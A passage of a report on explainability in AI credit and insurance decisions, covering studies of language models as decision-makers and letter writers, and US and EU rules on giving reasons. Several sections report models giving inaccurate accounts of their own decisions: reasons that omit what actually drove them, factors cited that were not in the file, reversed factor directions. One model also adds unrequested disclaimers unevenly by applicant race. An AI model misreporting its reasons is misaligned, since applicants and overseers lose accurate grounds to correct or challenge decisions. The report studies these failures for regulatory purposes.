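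Such tests use artificial applicants, so the bank should also look at real ones. Suppose a refusal letter gives four reasons, which are high balances, missed payments, recent enquiries and a short credit history, and the bank finds 100 past applicants who match on all four. If the bank lent to only four of them, the letter is probably sound. If it lent to 33, the same proportion that the FinRegLab models approved when the inputs were random, the letter omits whatever separated the refused applicant from those 33 people.

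## Can a language model make or explain a regulated decision?

The bank in the earlier examples could replace its boosted trees with a language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Or it could keep the trees and use a language model to read applicants' documents or write refusal letters. These uses fail in different ways, so the bank has to test each separately.

### Predicting defaults and deciding claims

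A bank can get a probability of default from a language model without training it on past loans, by putting the applicant's details into a prompt, perhaps with a few past cases. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 on the Taiwanese credit card data, with 12 past cases in the prompt. The model's AUC was 0.719, compared with 0.793 for the boosting program AdaBoost and 0.733 for logistic regression, both trained on 24,000 accounts.

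Among 2,000 test customers, the language model flagged about 54 more of the 442 defaulters than AdaBoost did, but also about 122 more people who repaid. A bank that wants to catch more defaulters could instead lower AdaBoost's cut-off, and would probably turn away fewer good customers than if it used the language model. Telling the language model to act as a random forest, another tree-based method, made no significant difference. Putting a real random forest's prediction into the prompt raised the language model's AUC to 0.782, still slightly below the forest's 0.790.

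Other tests on loan data gave similar results. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave Lending Club applications to three small language models. The best had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.73 for boosted trees. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a simple prompt that asked GPT to play the borrower and predict its own repayment did barely better than chance, at 0.505 against 0.643. Training helps. *LendNova* (2026) reports that a language model trained on credit data had an AUC 3.63 per cent below the industry baseline. Lenders have little reason to prefer a language model for an application that consists of a table of numbers.

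Insurance claims should suit language models better, because the evidence is mostly text. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3,780 synthetic claim files for car, property and health insurance. The models were right about whether to pay in 74 to 80 per cent of cases, while claims experts who reviewed a sample were right in 97 per cent. The models got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73 per cent. Newer models may do better, but evidence is often missing or contradictory in real files, which is rare in the synthetic ones.

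### Running the same case again

Boosted trees give the same score every time they receive the same input. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, set temperature to zero and ran financial tasks 16 times each. Two small models produced identical text every time, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs. These figures overstate the problem for a lender that needs only a yes or a no, because different wording does not always mean a different decision.

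A bank may not be able to set a model's temperature. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), the OpenAI models and two recent Claude models rejected a temperature setting, and Google's Gemini models ignored it. The bank then has to measure consistency by running the same input many times. If five runs give identical answers, the bank can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of a different answer is below about 45 per cent per run. Showing that the chance is below 1 per cent, with the same confidence, takes about 299 identical answers, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05.

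The customer's writing style can also change the result. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told language models to rewrite real complaints about American financial firms without changing the facts, using 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time, two versions of the same complaint got different answers about whether to pay money. Some rewrites did change the facts, but the disagreement persisted among those that two models had checked and passed.

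The average gaps between social groups were within half a percentage point, so an audit of group averages would find little wrong. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style nearly removed one model's education gap but did not make individual decisions more stable. A firm could hardly explain a refusal by telling a customer that she would have got her money back if she had worded her complaint differently.

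Updating a model can also change its decisions. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes a credit application that one model version scored at 0.5580 and the next at 0.5488. The threshold for refusal was 0.55, so the first score led to a refusal and the second to a referral to a person. Each version repeated its own result in all ten runs. If the applicant disputes the refusal a year later, the bank will need access to the old version to reproduce it.

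### Reasons that are not in the file

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small language models real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each application appeared in two versions with the same finances. The original version kept the actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and the altered version used a mostly white neighbourhood with similar relative income. Three of the models refused the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the altered ones.

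The models also had to choose reasons from the nine standard codes in federal mortgage data. The prompt contained no credit history. Yet when a model adapted for finance refused both versions of an application from a Black neighbourhood in Georgia, it selected credit history as a reason for 52.6 per cent of the originals and 45.9 per cent of the altered versions. The gap is a sign of bias, but even the lower rate would make the model unusable for American notices, since a lender may cite only factors it actually considered.

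Mistral-7B refused the original and altered applications at nearly the same rate, so it would have passed a test that compared only outcomes. But for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3 per cent of the original refusals and 7.7 per cent of the altered ones. An applicant cannot tell from an unexplained "other" what to correct. Instructions to avoid discrimination did not reliably help, and across the four models, the gap in the use of "other" appeared more often with them.

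These results are probably more extreme than what a careful lender would see. The prompts stated each neighbourhood's minority share, which a lender has no good reason to supply, and left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. Larger models might also behave differently. Still, a lender that checks only approval rates would miss most of what Agarwal and colleagues found in the reasons.

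### Why a fluent reason is weak evidence

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the calculation that led to the decision. Given an applicant's file and a refusal, the model can produce a plausible reason for the refusal even if that reason had no effect on the decision.

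Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether a model's stated reasons reveal what influenced its decision by changing a sentence about religion in 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change flipped the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one of them.

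Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The 12 reasoning models tested acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 40 to 90 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, which are what a customer would normally receive. Exam hints are artificial, so the rates for credit decisions could be quite different.

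*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be a fair defence of the reasoning as a partial account, but it would not help a lender whose letter left out a principal reason, because Regulation B forbids that omission.

The bank could compute Shapley values instead of relying on the model's own explanation. AlMarri and colleagues did this for loan applications with 21 inputs, which took about 440 model runs per applicant. They also asked the models whether each input made repayment more or less likely. Gemma-2-9B answered that a high debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but its Shapley values showed that high ratios raised its predictions of repayment. Shapley values are harder to compute when a model gives different answers to the same application, because the bank cannot easily tell whether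 the score moved because of the changed input or by chance.

### When the model only reads the documents

A bank might use a scorecard to make the decision and a language model only to copy facts from applicants' documents. Suppose the model reads a payslip and records $2,400 a month instead of $4,200. The bank rejects the applicant, and its letter gives insufficient income as the reason. The letter accurately describes the scorecard's calculation, so it would pass every test in the previous section, but the reason is false. The applicant can at least guess that something is wrong, because she knows what she earns.

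A language model's influence on a decision is harder to detect when the model only summarizes documents. Suppose a loan officer reads a model's one-page summary of sixty pages of bank statements and letters. The summary mentions two returned payments but omits a letter in which the applicant's old bank admits causing them. The officer refuses the loan because of the applicant's payment record. Regulation B ties the stated reasons for a refusal to what the officer reviewed, which was the summary. The omission therefore helped decide the case, although neither the refusal letter nor the lender's record of the decision mentions it.

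*InsClaimBench* suggests how often such errors might occur. Besides deciding claims, the models answered about 23 true-or-false questions per file, such as whether the customer had disclosed a fact truthfully. The best model answered 95.5 per cent correctly, slightly more than the experts' 94.0 per cent. But it got every question right in only 36.9 per cent of files, compared with 92.5 per cent for the experts on their sample. The model's mistakes were spread over most files, while the experts' were concentrated in a few. An insurer that checks a few files will therefore find errors quickly, but cannot fix the problem by setting aside the difficult files.

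The models also got 29 to 40 per cent of cases wrong when a new fact should have reversed their judgment on a broader issue, such as what caused the loss, even though they had judged the original versions correctly. A system needs to handle this kind of change when a customer sends in a missing document after a refusal.

A firm can reduce these risks by storing the source page with every extracted fact and keeping the summary and model version with the application. Staff also need to open the documents themselves, at least before refusing an application.

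### Turning Shapley values into a letter

The bank could also use SHAP to work out the reasons from its boosted trees and have a language model put them into plain words. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* that three commercial models almost always kept the right set of top inputs when they were given the ranking. When the models had to rank the inputs themselves, their rankings generally matched the credit model's poorly. The bank should therefore always give the language model the reasons instead of having it work them out.

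A full letter leaves more room for error than a list. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about loan applicants, employees, school pupils and law school applicants. Each model received the person's details and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. They checked whether the text gave the right values, direction (whether the input helped or hurt) and order.

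| Model | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

If errors were independent, a model with 98.6 per cent accuracy would still get the direction of at least one input wrong in about 4 per cent of letters with three inputs. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure would be about 64 per cent. Most of these errors presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result, which in an American notice would be a false reason. In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but the weaker models tended to describe it as a drawback because that sounds more natural.

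GPT-4o-mini correctly named the main factor in a loan refusal for 90 per cent of men but only 65 per cent of women. This was because it tended to name the checking account whatever the SHAP values showed, and the checking account was the main factor for 57 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. Hiding the applicant's sex would not fix this, because the error came from the other data in the file.

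The two most accurate models had no significant gaps of this kind, but they treated groups differently in other ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, 38 per cent of its letters to non-white applicants and 12 per cent of those to white applicants included a note that race and gender had played no role. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut the share of their letters with the note to 10 per cent. The letters were limited to 250 words, and those with the note covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

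Only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups when protected characteristics were hidden from them. With 100 people in each data set, the study could have missed small differences. Van den Bulck and colleagues also point out a conflict between accuracy and privacy. A bank can keep its customers' data on its own computers by running a small model there, but the small models wrote the less accurate letters.

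An American lender gains little from taking this risk, since it can meet its duty with a fixed sentence for each reason code. A European firm has more to gain, because the GDPR requires an explanation that the customer can understand. Before sending a draft, the firm could use software to check every value and direction in it against the SHAP output.

### Outside the guidance but inside the law

The April 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act contain no such exception. If a bank replaces its boosted trees with a language model, the guidance no longer covers how to validate the model, but the bank must still give every rejected applicant accurate reasons, which are harder to find. Regulation B's commentary explains how to draw reasons from a scoring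 system or from an officer's review, but a prompted language model fits neither description well.

In Datta and Prahallad's combined method, a random forest produces a first probability and a language model turns it into the final one. The guidance covers the random forest but not the language model. A bank would still be unwise to validate only the random forest.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns banks that the exclusion does not free them from scrutiny, because examiners can still ask how they test and challenge these systems. The OCC's November 2026 framework, which covers generative AI in credit decisions, supports that view. The article adds that insurers can now use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a bank may have to pay for a faulty system's mistakes itself.

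Singapore's proposed guidelines, the EU's AI Act and the data protection rules of the EU and Britain do not exclude language models. Under the AI Act, a language model that assesses consumers' creditworthiness is high-risk, as boosted trees used for the same task would be, but one that only writes the decision letter probably is not.

It is hard to tell how many firms let language models influence these decisions. According to figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, 38 per cent of American mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and 63 per cent of those relied on outside suppliers for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. These figures cover all types of AI, not just language models. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy many of the country's mortgages from lenders, have since required lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. A lender that sells them mortgages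 may therefore have to keep records that the bank supervisors' guidance does not require.

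## When may a prediction be used without an explanation?

Many of a bank's predictions do not require it to give reasons. For example, a bank that forecasts how much cash its customers will withdraw at Christmas owes none of them an explanation, although its supervisor may ask how the forecast works. When a bank does have a duty to give reasons, switching to another type of model does not remove that duty.

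### What triggers the duty

A customer's right to an explanation depends on whether the prediction affected her individually, how serious the effect was, whether that effect was unfavorable, how much of the decision a human made, and whether an exception applies. American and European law give these factors different weight.

A model can use a person's data without affecting her individually. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that only calculates how much capital a bank needs for its loans is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the bank also uses it to score applicants. If the bank instead builds a separate scoring system that takes the capital model's estimates as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk. An explanation of that system might give a rejected applicant little new information, such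 as that her "estimated probability of default" counted against her.

American credit law lists the actions that count as adverse, so a lender that refuses someone a $300 store card owes the same reasons as one that refuses a mortgage. The EU test is whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. For credit models, the Commission's draft also requires that the system affect access to an essential service, and it excludes premium credit cards and holiday loans from that category. If a provider can show that its system is meant only for holiday loans, Article 86 of the AI Act gives a rejected applicant no right to an explanation. The applicant might still have that right under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, because neither depends on that classification.

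In the US, an applicant who gets the loan she asked for has no right to reasons. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers only decisions that the person considers harmful. The GDPR has no such condition, so a borrower who was approved automatically can still ask how the software assessed her.

American lenders must give reasons for their decisions whether or not they used a computer. Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation depends on how much of the decision was automated, and the penalties for violating it can be substantial. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) discusses a €492,000 fine on a financial firm that automatically refused credit cards to customers with good credit and then failed to explain the refusals properly.

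The table applies these tests to five common cases.

| Case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refused personal loan | The lender owes the principal reasons, whoever or whatever decided | The customer can ask for an explanation under the GDPR if software decided alone, or under national credit law if it took any part in the assessment |
| Card payment blocked for suspected fraud | Regulation B requires no reasons | Payments law generally requires notice of the refusal and, if possible, the reasons; the GDPR adds a right only if the effect is serious |
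| Money-laundering alert | The bank owes no reasons and may not reveal that it has reported the customer | The same |
| Motor premium | The insurer owes a notice if a credit report raised the price above the neutral level | The GDPR gives a right to an explanation only if software set a price that effectively shuts the driver out |
| Marketing offer | The bank owes no reasons to people who don't get one; an offer based on credit files must say so | The customer normally has no right to an explanation, but can object to profiling for marketing |

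Small differences in the facts can determine whether an explanation is required. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a card issuer does not take adverse action when it declines a purchase because heavy use in a short time suggests fraud. If the issuer then closes the account or cuts the customer's limit, that generally is adverse action. Regulation B does not apply to debit cards because they involve no credit.

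Mistakes in marketing predictions are hard to correct because a customer who is never offered a cheap loan doesn't know that a model excluded her. A right to ask for reasons would therefore hardly help her.

### Fraud, suspicion and trade secrets

The usual argument for keeping fraud checks secret is that fraudsters would otherwise learn to evade them. For example, a forger who learns that a bank's software caught him because the fonts on his payslip didn't match will use the right fonts next time. This is a good argument, but it supports hiding how the bank detects fraud more than hiding the accusation.

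The AI Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. Under the Commission's draft, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the lender may still use the output when it assesses creditworthiness. A system that labels a genuine payslip as forged could therefore lead to a loan being refused, even though the system isn't high-risk. The applicant could still use the GDPR if nobody reviewed the refusal, because the exemption covers only the AI Act. In the US, Regulation B's exclusion for suspected fraud covers purchases, not loan applications, so a lender that suspects a forged payslip must still give the applicant a reason, such as that it could not verify her income.

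The act contains no such exemption for life and health insurance. William Fry's *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that a system that sets premiums remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud check counts as a separate system. The lack of an exemption has a limited practical effect, because an insurer can buy its fraud software separately and software that checks claims is outside the high-risk category anyway.

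Systems that look for money laundering don't qualify for the fraud exemption, but they are still not high-risk unless the bank links them to its credit scoring. The bank's staff usually investigate an alert, and they report the customer to the authorities if they find grounds for suspicion. The European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), part of a separate regulation that applies from July 2027, bars the bank and its staff from telling the customer about the assessment or the report. National laws already contain similar bans.

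Suppose a bank's software flags 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are laundering money. If the bank told all 1,000 that they were flagged, it would warn the launderers. Because it tells nobody, the other 950 can't clear up a misunderstanding, for example by showing that a large deposit came from the sale of a house.

Despite the ban on tipping off, a customer may still be entitled to an explanation of what the bank does next. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the same regulation, allows a bank to use AI to decide whether to take on or keep a customer, but a person must meaningfully intervene. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report to the authorities. This exception is awkward to apply because a bank that explained every refusal except those that followed a report would reveal the report by its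 silence. The bank needs wording that is true whether or not it has made a report and does not reveal which, so innocent customers will probably also get explanations with little detail.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold an explanation. Regulation B has no exception for them, and giving one applicant four reasons reveals little about a model. In the EU, an authority or court decides how much a firm may keep secret, and the Court of Justice applies the same procedure when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

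### Should regulators accept models that predict better but explain less?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think firms should sometimes be allowed to use predictions without explanations, but they would begin with ordinary requirements. For critical activities, a firm would use an interpretable model or explain an opaque one, probably with several methods because different people need different explanations. The firm would set an explainability standard for each use, with stricter standards where errors would do more harm or where customers and regulators are likely to want reasons. Developers who chose a complex model would have to show how much better it performs than simpler ones, including on substantially different inputs.

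A model that still fell short of the standard could receive a waiver only if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models and the shortfall was limited. The firm would frequently test the model for stability and repeatability, including with outside testers, and monitor its outputs. It might also need stricter control of its data, more human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme situations. If a model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly.

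Some of these safeguards would be more useful than others. A repeatability test would be useful for a language model, but even a bad boosted-tree model would pass it. A circuit breaker can respond only to what it measures. It could stop a lending model within hours if approvals jumped from 60 to 90 per cent of applicants. It would be much slower to catch the model that treated a blank income box as a good sign, because the resulting defaults would take a year or two to appear.

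Models that set a bank's capital are a harder case, because current rules might not allow opaque ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that a ban would discourage banks from developing models that measure risk well. They suggest allowing such models only for certain types of risk and loan, or applying a stricter output floor. For the bank in the earlier example, raising the floor from 72.5 to 85 per cent, an invented figure, would raise the capital it needs from €5.8 billion to €6.8 billion. The extra €1 billion would protect depositors against undetected faults in the model, but it would not help an applicant whom the same model had wrongly rejected.

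A supervisor's waiver also couldn't override consumer law. An American lender with a waiver would still have to give every rejected applicant accurate reasons, so the proposal would matter most for uses such as calculating capital and loan-loss provisions and detecting fraud. In *Navigating the Neural Network*, Hammer (2024) similarly proposes matching explainability requirements to the impact and risk of each use of AI in finance. Hammer considers explainability a foundation for policy but "not a panacea".

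The consumer organisation BEUC argues that people cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they don't know why a firm made them. That is a little too strong, since an applicant can ask for a review without knowing why she was refused. But if one of the 200 entries in her credit file belongs to somebody else, she will find the mistake much more easily when the lender tells her which entries affected the decision.

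Other critics prefer to judge models by their results. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators of medical AI should put less weight on explanations and more on testing whether products are safe and effective. A banking regulator that followed this advice would check how often a model is wrong, and for whom, without asking how it works.

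### What would settle the argument

To justify a waiver, a firm would have to show that its opaque model beats the best interpretable one, not just logistic regression, on loans made after the training period. It would also have to show that its safeguards catch the faults an explanation would have revealed. The firm could test this by planting faults in a copy of the model and counting how many its monitoring finds.

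BEUC's argument depends on whether the explanations are true and what customers do with them. It would be much stronger if lenders' records showed that many people who received specific reasons had errors corrected, and that people who received vague ones did not. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how much detail rejected applicants get beyond the legal minimum. No lender appears to have published such a trial.

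Outcome testing cannot rely on a bank's ordinary lending records alone, because they show which approved borrowers defaulted but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank could estimate this by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise reject. If it turns down 20,000 applicants a year, lends to 400 of them chosen at random, and 120 default, it can estimate the default rate among rejected applicants at 30 per cent, give or take 4.5 points. It would probably lose money on those loans, which helps to explain why lenders seldom run such tests.

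### What the substitutes can do

Giving reasons for a decision is supposed to deter discrimination, help people correct errors and reapply, and protect the firm from faults in its own models, and no substitute does all three.

| Substitute | Discrimination | Errors about one person | Reapplying | Protecting the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Weak, because a reviewer sees one case at a time | Useful if the reviewer checks the original documents | No help | Some help with unusual cases |
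| Appeal | Weak | Good, if the customer can tell what is wrong | Helps only if the reply contains reasons | Little |
| Outcome testing | Good at finding patterns | Misses them | No help | Good, but often late |
| Limits on use | Reduce the number of people affected | No help | No help | Good |

The column on reapplying is nearly empty. Even if a bank checks its model thoroughly and treats everyone fairly, a rejected applicant without an explanation still won't know whether to pay off a credit card or wait a year before reapplying.

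The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI was more accurate than the person. Showing people explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

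Reviewers can judge a prediction better when they have information that the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They could compare it with other information about the families, which a loan officer who sees only a score can't do.

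Even a fairly good reviewer can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer reverses 30 of those, but also 38 of the 950 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 58. The review may still be worthwhile, because wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 20 and the other 38 errors fall on the bank, which can absorb them more easily. A regulator who looked only at how often staff overrule the model would see neither the rise in total errors nor the fall in wrongful refusals.

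Firms also claim to have human review when there is hardly any. The fraud-prevention company Meelo cites a decision that found Uber's reviews of account deactivations to be a formality, though Uber disputes this and has announced an appeal. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist for judging whether human intervention can work, and DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to companies too. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and proposes criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. A simpler test would be to slip some files with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

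Appeals let the customer bring new information, but few people use them, as the 0.2 per cent alleged in the UnitedHealth case suggests. A lender that wants to offer appeals instead of reasons would have to make appealing very easy, or review a random sample of refusals without waiting for complaints.

Outcome testing is the best substitute for an explanation when looking for discrimination, if the firm is large enough. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of men and 57 per cent of women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, but with 10,000 of each it almost never would. The bank also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so they often have to estimate it from names and addresses.

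Regulation B no longer contains the effects test, so it doesn't require a lender that finds a gap in outcomes to close it. If Congress replaced the duty to give reasons with a duty to test outcomes, it would also have to require lenders to act on the results. Otherwise applicants would lose their enforceable right to reasons and get only a report they may never see.

A firm can also limit what an opaque model is allowed to do. For example, a bank might let boosted trees approve people its scorecard had rejected, but never reject anyone the scorecard had approved. The trees could then only help applicants, and the bank could still gain from their better predictions. However, someone who failed both models could argue that the trees also contributed to her refusal, and under Regulation B the bank might have to explain the trees' result as well as the scorecard's.
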